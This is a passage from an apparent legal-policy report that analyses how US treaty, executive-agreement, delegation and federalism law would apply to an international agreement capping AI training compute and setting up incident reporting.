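The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones, so Senator Henry Jackson of Washington won an amendment urging the president not to accept lower American levels in a future treaty. Congress can therefore bargain over a majority-approved agreement much as the Senate does over a treaty. The episode also partly answers Henkin's doubt about disarmament, since Congress approved a major nuclear agreement by this route. Senators have tried to limit the precedent. When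 the Senate consented to several later arms treaties, it declared that it intended to approve militarily significant limits only as treaties.

When the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the two governments kept to it without a new vote. Each separately stated that it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the old limits as long as the other showed similar restraint. Because Section 2573 covers only actions that "obligate" the United States, it does not cover political pledges, even those with large military effects.

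How the section applies to AI depends on what an agreement restricts. A ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval would limit armaments and very likely need a treaty or a statute, but a duty to test such weapons before use probably would not. The training cap is a less obvious case, because a data centre is not a weapon. But a cap that covered the Pentagon's own models could hold back weapons and intelligence systems that depend on them, so a careful administration would go to Congress.

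These questions will soon come up in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported in November 2026 (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*) that governments had agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for these weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

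A binding agreement would probably be a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the discussions began. The Senate has voted on every protocol to that convention that the United States has joined, so a new one would likely need a two-thirds Senate vote. A non-binding text would need no vote in Congress, and the Pentagon could implement it through its own directives.

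### What Congress must be told

Congress has mostly responded to executive agreements by demanding information about them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that the president had not submitted as a treaty. In 2022, Congress extended the duty to some non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains the current rules.

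Each month, the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts the government finalised the previous month, with a detailed account of the legal authority for each. Congress can therefore see a signed agreement before it enters into force and try to block it by statute. The State Department must publish the information within 120 days after an agreement enters into force or a non-binding instrument becomes operative.

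A non-binding instrument qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a written request for the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people whom the United States had removed, and the State Department later supplied the text.

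The gaps matter for AI:

- The act exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Much cooperation on military AI could fall under this exemption.
- Officials must write down the substance of an oral binding agreement, but the act has no clear equivalent for an oral non-binding one.
- The legal explanations can be thin. For every non-binding instrument it had reported through October 2025, the State Department cited only the president's general power to represent the country abroad.

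Reporting an agreement to Congress also doesn't require Congress to approve it. Congress can demand more, and the Congressional Research Service describes "report-and-wait" laws that delay an agreement while Congress reviews it. Congress passed one for the Iran deal in 2015. A majority of the Senate opposed the deal, but only 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, and the deal went ahead.

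### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 appear to be non-binding. Neither government has published a signed text or a date of entry into force, and their announcements contain no duty to report.

An unpublished document could change this assessment. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had not intended to make one. If American and Chinese officials signed a detailed memorandum about the channel, whether it was binding would depend more on its wording than on how they described it.

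The United States and China have held their AI dialogue at least once. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade consultations in September, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The White House promised another exchange by November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

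Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but there is no public report of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Shenzhen meeting instead produced a looser pledge. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. If the pledge is oral and non-binding, the State Department may have no duty to write it down for Congress. If it is written, the Defense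 Department exemption could cover it.

The channel itself should be easier for Congress to examine. It is important to relations with China and has attracted wide public interest, two of the factors the State Department considers when deciding what to report. If the department treats the channel as a qualifying instrument that became operative in late September, it must publish the text by late January 2027.

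Trump could also make the channel binding without the Senate. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the agreement entered into force on signature as an executive agreement. A similar promise about government AI systems would be well within a president's powers, but covering private laboratories would still take a statute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

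## Treaties that need a statute before they work in the United States

A ratified treaty capping AI training probably would not immediately bind every American AI company, even though Article VI of the US Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes. A self-executing provision becomes federal law on ratification, and courts can apply it like a statute. A non-self-executing provision binds the country under international law on ratification, but needs implementing legislation to take effect domestically. One treaty can contain both kinds of provision.

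### From Spanish land grants to a Texas murder case

Chief Justice John Marshall drew the distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). Spain had ceded Florida to the United States in an 1819 treaty, and the English text provided that earlier Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Two men relied on this clause to claim land east of the Mississippi. Marshall read it as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants by statute, and because Congress had not done so, the two men lost. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court considered the Spanish text, which confirmed the grants by the treaty's own force, and held instead that the clause was self-executing.

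The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the 1993 rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations entitled him to have the Mexican consulate told of his arrest, but the police never informed him of this right. He did not raise this until after his trial and first appeal, which was too late under Texas procedure.

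In March 2004, in the *Avena* case brought by Mexico, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and must review their convictions and sentences regardless of state deadlines. In February 2005 President George W. Bush signed a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later, his administration gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. The Texas courts refused to reopen Medellín's case.

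The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. Everyone accepted that the *Avena* judgment bound the United States under international law, so the dispute was about its effect in Texas. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, found that the protocol gave the international court jurisdiction but did not cover the effect of its judgments. The duty to obey came from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply". Roberts read those words as a promise of future action by governments. The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He thought the veto would be pointless if American courts had to enforce the judgment anyway.

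Bush's memorandum failed because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. Roberts reasoned that the Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic force of their own. A president who tried to give them that force was acting against the will of Congress, and presidential power is weakest in that situation. The Court had upheld Carter's agreement with Iran because presidents had long settled financial claims, but that practice did not extend to ordering state courts to reopen criminal convictions.

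Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The following January, the International Court of Justice held that the execution had violated the court's order to postpone it.

If the United States ratified a non-self-executing treaty capping AI training and Congress passed no law to implement it, the president would be in Bush's position. The president could stop federal agencies from training large models and use any powers existing statutes granted, but could not rely on the treaty to order a private company to stop.

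### The argument over treaty wording

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg, thought the majority had misread both the Constitution and the Court's history. He listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, and found only two that went the other way, one of them *Foster*. Few of those provisions had clear wording on whether they needed a statute. Breyer did not expect such wording, because countries give treaties domestic effect in different ways. Britain almost always needs an act of Parliament, while the Netherlands can apply many treaties directly, so negotiators have little reason to settle the question in the treaty. He also feared the ruling would put at risk about 70 other treaties that send disputes to the International Court of Justice.

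In his dissent in Medellín v. Texas, Justice Breyer preferred to look at a treaty provision's subject to decide whether it is self-executing, meaning that courts can enforce it without a statute. He would leave a promise to stay at peace to politicians but let judges enforce a specific right to inherit property, since they handle such disputes every day. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that under this approach senators would not know what they were voting for until a court ruled. He also denied that a treaty needs any special wording to be self-executing.

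In *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*, a Federalist Society online debate, one participant objected to the distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties because the Supremacy Clause makes all treaties federal law. Ted Cruz, who had argued the case for Texas, answered that the distinction was about 200 years old. *Supreme Court to Bush* (2008), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, predicted that lawyers would cite the decision to support a presumption against self-execution. Justice Stevens, who supplied the sixth vote for Texas, rejected any such presumption, and the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement found no general presumption for or against self-execution.

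Breyer's historical argument is stronger, but an AI treaty would probably need a statute under either approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require states to prohibit training runs and monitor research. Those obligations are directed at governments, and a judge could not turn them into a licensing system. The Senate can also remove any doubt by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992.

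### What only Congress can supply

Some treaty provisions need a statute no matter how clearly the treaty is written. Mulligan reports that lower courts have said this about provisions that spend money, create crimes or raise taxes, which they regard as exclusive powers of Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on whether these provisions need a statute.

New regulatory powers usually need a statute too. A self-executing treaty ranks equally with federal statutes, so it could in theory authorise an agency to license training runs. But the agency would have no budget for the work and no criminal penalties for companies that ignored it. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could license AI models or classify AI research, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The closest precedent they cite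 is the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government keep nuclear research secret.

| Obligation | What the executive branch could do alone | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Limit the government's own training runs | A ban on private runs, a permit system and penalties |
| Limits on research and model weights | Keep the government's own research and models secret | A ban on private publication or release |
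| Inspection of private facilities | Admit inspectors to federal data centres | Power to enter company sites and money for the system |
| Binding decisions by an international body | Vote in the body and carry out decisions about federal systems | Any effect on private companies |
| Incident notification | Report what officials already know | A general duty on companies to report incidents |

Every obligation therefore needs legislation when it applies to private companies, although existing statutes cover small parts of some obligations. Incident notification needs the least legislation, since the government could start by reporting incidents in its own systems while Congress considered a reporting law.

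Americans have long disputed whether Congress must pass such a law. In 1796 the House of Representatives debated whether to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to pay because the treaty had already committed the nation. James Madison replied that a House with no choice would merely carry out another branch's will. The House approved the money by 51 votes to 48, and no court has settled the question since. Other governments would be safer assuming that Congress may refuse to pass the law.

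### Eighteen months without a chemical weapons law

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. Members then had 30 days to declare the chemical plants it covered. The government could describe its own weapons stocks and admit international inspectors to the sites where it was destroying them. But Congress had not yet passed a law requiring private companies to report their activities or let inspectors in.

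Few members of Congress objected to the implementing bill itself. The Senate passed a version in May 1997. The House attached it to a bill on sanctions over missile technology for Iran, and President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The implementing act became law on 21 October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. The Commerce Department did not issue detailed regulations until December 1999, and inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000.

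During that time the United States did not make the full industrial declarations it had promised, while companies in other member countries were already receiving inspectors. Without the industry support that the chemical treaty had, a training cap could wait longer for its statute, and the delay would matter more. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, an eighteen-month delay would let a developer do with 10^24 FLOP what had required about 5 × 10^24 at the start.

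The simplest precaution is to pass the statute before ratifying. When the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in February 1986, it required the president to wait for implementing legislation before ratifying. The United States ratified in November 1988, after Congress had made genocide a federal crime. Passing the statute first avoids a breach but keeps other countries waiting. A congressional-executive agreement can avoid both problems if Congress approves the text and enacts the domestic rules in one bill.

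### When a newer statute conflicts with a treaty

Passing the statute doesn't guarantee that American law will continue to match the treaty. Under the later-in-time rule, when a self-executing treaty and a federal statute conflict, courts apply whichever is newer. Mulligan notes that non-self-executing provisions are outside this rule because they do not displace existing law. If the training cap took effect through an implementing act, Congress could amend or repeal that act.

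The rule affects only domestic law. In the late 1960s the United States joined a UN Security Council embargo on Rhodesia, then under white minority rule. In 1971 Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) a federal appeals court recognised that the law violated American treaty obligations but held that Congress was entitled to pass it. The imports were therefore legal under American law even though they put the United States in breach of the UN Charter.

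Congress can also create a conflict with a treaty in the act that implements it. The 1998 chemical weapons act allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Congress would be tempted to include a similar clause in an AI statute, which would seriously concern China. US law would then let American officials turn inspectors away, and China's only remedies would be diplomatic pressure or retaliation.

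### Thresholds that change after ratification

The most difficult case is a rule that an international body changes after Congress has voted. Suppose Congress enacts a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a company in Texas begins an approved run of 5 × 10^23. During the run, the head of the technical body in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses the emergency power to lower the cap to 10^23. If the statute contains the old number, the run is still legal under U.S. law, even though it puts the United States in breach of the agreement.

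Congress could instead ban any run above the limit that the technical body sets from time to time. A court would then have to decide whether foreign officials can change American law. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is the closest precedent.

The case arose from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Its parties agreed to end production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries by 2005, except for "critical uses" approved at later meetings. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also set conditions, including that countries should take account of existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council,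 an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the conditions and that the parties' decisions were law.

The court ruled for the agency. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or it had allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid that constitutional problem, they read the protocol as an "agreement to agree" and the later decisions as political commitments. If the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, they said, nobody would think American traffic law had changed.

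Judge Edwards stressed in his concurrence that the ruling did not decide whether an international tribunal's judgments could bind American courts. The description of the decisions as merely political is also open to doubt, and *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned it soon after the ruling. The protocol bans production except for the amount the parties permit, so a country that produced more would seem to break the treaty itself.

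The court also distinguished these decisions from "adjustments", which tighten the protocol's limits more quickly than a formal amendment would. Congress had written adjustments into the Clean Air Act by defining the protocol to include them, and the court did not rule on whether that definition was constitutional. Congress was more careful with methyl bromide, telling the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so later changes could not make the American schedule stricter. An AI statute could use either method. Adopting future thresholds in advance would keep American law up to date but invite a constitutional challenge. The statute could avoid that risk by using only the thresholds in force on a fixed date, but it would soon be outdated.

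### How much Congress can delegate

The challenge would rely on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its legislative power. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much room Congress has to delegate to an American agency. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and others. Congress set no maximum rate for these payments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, using projections from a private company. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent of certain revenues. A consumer group argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC, and that the FCC had passed it on to the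 company.

The Court rejected both claims six to three. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority, and more guidance when the power affects the whole economy. The communications statute met this test even though it described the subsidised services as "evolving" with technology. The private company's role was acceptable because it only made recommendations, which the FCC could revise before they took effect.

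Under this reasoning, Congress could probably let an American agency adjust a training cap if the statute explained which dangers justified a change and how far the agency could go. An international body could advise the agency, as the private company advised the FCC. But the decision offers little support for making the body's thresholds automatically binding, because no American official would have the final say.

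The draft's requirement that a Chinese inspector approve mid-sized training runs has the same weakness. Having an American agency issue the formal permit would not help if the agency had to refuse whenever the inspector objected. A company could also invoke the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant federal authority, because none of them would have appointed the inspector.

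### Ways to write a changing threshold into law

The most promising solution is to let an American agency adopt each new threshold as a domestic rule. The Controlled Substances Act already does something similar. When the 1961 UN narcotics convention requires control of another drug, the Attorney General must issue an order controlling it, even without the usual medical and scientific findings. The Attorney General still chooses which of the act's categories to put the drug in, and American law changes when the order is issued, not when the international decision is made.

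Speed is the main difficulty. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, since agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments. Congress could let a temporary rule take effect at once and have the agency take comments afterwards. Federal law already exempts some foreign affairs matters and urgent cases from the normal procedure, but a specific provision would be easier to defend in court than reliance on those exemptions.

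Treaties on technical subjects often use tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough members object by a deadline. Amendments to the main convention on safety at sea usually work this way. Tacit acceptance avoids a new ratification for each change, but it settles only the international obligation, so the United States would still need a domestic rule. Some treaties also let a country that objects opt out of the change. If either the United States or China opted out, a cap on AI training would be badly weakened.

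Congress could give itself time to object to a changed threshold before it takes effect. In a footnote in *Medellín*, Justice Stevens suggested enforcing international judgments after a waiting period, and pointed to a law that delayed international fishery agreements for 120 days. Congress would have to pass a law to block the threshold during that period, and a president who supported the change could veto it. A 120-day wait would also defeat the purpose of an emergency change.

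Having Congress vote on every new cap is the safest course constitutionally but also the slowest, so a workable statute might require votes only for large changes. Congress could let an agency set the cap between, say, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, under stated criteria, and promise a fast vote on any cap outside that range. The American representative on the international council could then withhold approval of a cap outside the range until Congress had voted. This would prevent a breach only if the treaty also barred the head of the technical body from making such a change alone, even for thirty days.

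## The treaty power, the states and state AI laws

The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. States run most policing and schooling and make much of the law on local business. The federalism objection to treaties is that they let the federal government bypass this division. The president and two-thirds of the Senate could make a treaty on a subject that belongs to the states, and Congress could then implement it with a statute it could not have passed without the treaty.

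### Migratory birds and a chemical burn

This is roughly what happened with migratory birds. Congress restricted hunting them in 1913, but two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. In 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new hunting law in 1918. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing it.

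The Supreme Court ruled seven to two against the state in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, the statute was valid too, as a necessary and proper means of carrying it out. He rejected Missouri's Tenth Amendment argument because the Constitution expressly gives the national government the power to make treaties. Holmes accepted that the treaty power might have limits, and stressed that no state could protect birds that flew across its borders.

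The decision alarmed conservatives after 1945, when the United Nations began drafting human rights treaties. Some feared that Congress could use such treaties to override segregation laws in the South. Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment under which a treaty could take effect as domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. President Eisenhower opposed him. In February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text, then voted 60 to 31 for a milder substitute aimed at executive agreements, one vote short of the required two-thirds. But the campaign had already affected policy, because Eisenhower's Secretary of State had assured senators that the administration would not join the human rights covenants.

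In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider Holmes's reasoning. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

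All nine justices voted to overturn her conviction, for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, did not rule on the scope of the treaty power. He would not read the act to cover a purely local crime unless Congress had clearly said so, because that reading would upset the balance between federal and state power.

Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the act plainly covered what Bond had done, so they had to address the constitutional question. Scalia, joined by Thomas, argued that Congress may pass laws to help the president make treaties, for instance by paying for negotiators, but that a treaty gives Congress no new power to implement it. Thomas also argued that treaties must concern relations between nations and cannot regulate purely domestic matters. Alito thought the convention itself exceeded the treaty power if it required the United States to criminalise conduct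 like Bond's.

Scalia's reading fits the Constitution's text closely, but under it the president and Senate could bind the country to promises that only the fifty state legislatures could keep, which is an odd result. *Missouri v. Holland* remains the law, but after *Bond*, a statute implementing an AI treaty should state explicitly which private activities it covers.

### Training is interstate commerce

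Congress probably would not need the treaty power to limit AI training, because its power over interstate and foreign commerce is much broader than it was in 1913. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing, in total, affects the national market. Limits on a large training run are far easier to justify, since the developer buys chips made in Taiwan and sells access to the model across the country. Even a university that trains a model on its own machines produces weights that people in other states could download and use.

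The same power supports limits on releasing weights, inspections of data centres and a duty on companies to report incidents, although constitutional rights may restrict these measures. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, takes this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

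The treaty power mattered in *Bond* partly because the prosecutors had given up the argument that the statute regulated commerce. Congress could avoid that problem by defining each offence to require a link to interstate or foreign commerce.

Federalism becomes a more serious obstacle when a treaty regulates how people use AI locally. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because possessing a gun there was not an economic activity. Congress can regulate the company that sells facial recognition software, but its authority is weaker if it tells a county sheriff when to use that software, a teacher whether to let AI grade essays, or a state agency how to use AI to decide benefit claims. To promise other countries such rules, the government might have to rely on *Missouri v. Holland*, and a court that shared the doubts of Scalia, Thomas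 and Alito could reject the rules.

The five sample obligations mostly do not involve these uses. Incident notification comes closest to involving them, because a serious failure could happen in a police department or a state hospital.

### States cannot be drafted as inspectors

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress cannot make the states regulate an activity, even one that Congress can regulate itself. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that made local police chiefs and sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. Congress may ban sports betting directly, but it may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass or keep.

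The federal government therefore could not order California officials to inspect data centres, require Texas to outlaw large training runs, or forbid Texas from repealing such a law. Federal officials would have to enforce the treaty themselves. They could manage this for a few hundred large data centres, but it would be much harder under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which covers any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips. This is because local police might be the first to notice a hidden cluster and would have no duty to report it.

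The Supreme Court has never decided whether a treaty can override the anti-commandeering rule. The consular convention in Medellín's case offers some support for an exception, since its duties often fall on local police. But *Reid v. Covert* is a strong reason to expect that the rule applies to treaties too.

Under *Murphy*, the anti-commandeering rule does not stop Congress from even-handedly regulating an activity that both states and private parties engage in, so a general cap on AI training could cover a state institution such as the University of Texas. *Printz* left open whether Congress may require states merely to supply information, so a duty on state agencies to report AI incidents might survive a challenge.

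Congress can also ask states for help. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and enforce penalties, which avoids the problem because participation is voluntary. Congress could also offer states money, within limits. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid funding, which was over 10 percent of an average state's budget.

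### When an agreement displaces state law

A self-executing treaty or a valid federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, state law that conflicts with it. Executive agreements can sometimes do this too. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government in 1933, the Soviets assigned their claims to Russian assets in America to the United States. New York's policy was not to recognise the confiscations behind those claims. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), about a bank deposit, and *United States v. Pink* (1942), about an insurance company's assets, the Supreme Court held that the agreement overrode this policy.

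*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims. The agreement did not mention disclosure laws, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four that California's law interfered with the president's policy of settling the claims by negotiation.

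These cases could apply to state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

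Neither law would conflict with a training cap, because a company can comply with the cap and still publish its safety plan. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave the states with few new models to regulate, because their threshold is a hundred times higher.

Incident notification could cause a conflict. Suppose the United States and China agreed that companies would report certain incidents only to their national governments, which would keep the details secret. California law would still require a company in San Francisco to report those incidents to state officials. If the agreement's rule came from a federal statute or a self-executing treaty, it would prevail over state law. If it came from a sole executive agreement, the president would cite *Garamendi* to argue that it still prevailed, and California would answer that the Court in *Medellín* described this line of cases as a narrow one about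 settling claims. California would have the better argument. Its interest in the safety of companies on its own territory is also stronger than its interest in *Garamendi*, which concerned insurance policies sold in Europe before 1945.

The existing incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not displace any state law, because it sets no rules for companies.

### The order against state AI laws

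Trump has tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, without a treaty or a statute. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on 11 December, instructed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's preference for light national rules. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider pre-empting state rules.

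An executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, and an order is neither. Agencies can pre-empt state law only if Congress has authorised them to. *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (Brennan Center, 2025) points out that the order gives the Justice Department no new right to sue, so each lawsuit must rely on a federal statute or the Constitution. The president also cannot add conditions to federal grants without Congress's authorisation.

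The task force's broadest constitutional argument is likely to be the dormant commerce clause, a rule courts infer from Congress's power over trade. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or placing clearly excessive burdens on it. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this challenge would usually fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though the ban affected farmers across the country. The essay adds that AI companies can already adapt their services to each state.

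That last point is convincing for chatbots but less so for training. A company can switch off a feature for users in Colorado, but it cannot train the same model differently for each state. A state law that limited how companies train models elsewhere would therefore be more vulnerable than California's disclosure rules.

No court has settled the matter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. In July the FTC sought comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy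 group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

The order may still discourage states from legislating. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, describe a Utah bill on AI safety and transparency that won unanimous committee support but failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. They also say that they worked on an Arizona bill to label misleading synthetic media, and that work on it stopped after the order. The Utah case is better evidence, because timing is their only evidence that the order affected the Arizona bill.

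California continues to assert its authority over AI companies. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

### Pre-emption in Congress

Congress could pre-empt state AI rules, which the order cannot do, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a milder plan from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026.

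The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws and an Illinois law as targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, rules on how people use AI and control over their own purchases. Although Section 9 addresses the states, it should survive *Murphy*, which permits pre-emption when Congress regulates private companies and protects them from additional state rules.

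In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were drafting a different bill, which would also override state AI laws. That month, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. The House will then have a Democratic majority, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. A treaty partner would have little reason to object, since a state law stricter than an AI agreement requires would not put the United States in breach.

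The FRONTIER Act would not implement a training cap. The official in charge could raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but each final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, so Congress might have to amend it before carrying out a stricter treaty.

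### What federalism reservations withhold

The Senate has often dealt with federalism by attaching a statement to its consent to a treaty. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it stated its understanding that the federal government would implement the treaty where it had jurisdiction and that state and local governments would implement the rest. For matters under state and local jurisdiction, the federal government promised only to take appropriate measures so that those governments could act.

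This gives other countries less assurance that the states will comply but, unlike a reservation, it does not clearly reduce the United States' obligations to them. When the United States ratified the UN convention against transnational organised crime in 2005, it noted that federal criminal law does not reach some rare, purely local offences and that state law might not fill every gap. It therefore excluded such conduct from its obligations, while promising that this would not affect its cooperation with other countries. In 2006 it made a similar reservation to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which has a clause for federal states.

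China would lose almost nothing from a reservation that narrow under a training cap, because Congress can regulate practically every run large enough to matter. Chinese negotiators would have more reason to worry about broad wording that excluded anything "within the jurisdiction of the states". California could claim that such wording covered company safety rules or access to private buildings. Article 21 of the Vienna Convention also makes reservations reciprocal, so China could rely on the same exclusion against the United States.

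A broad federalism reservation would limit a treaty on police use of AI far more. Most American policing is local, so the reservation could leave more than 17,000 state and local police agencies outside the agreement.

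## Free speech limits on restricting AI research and models

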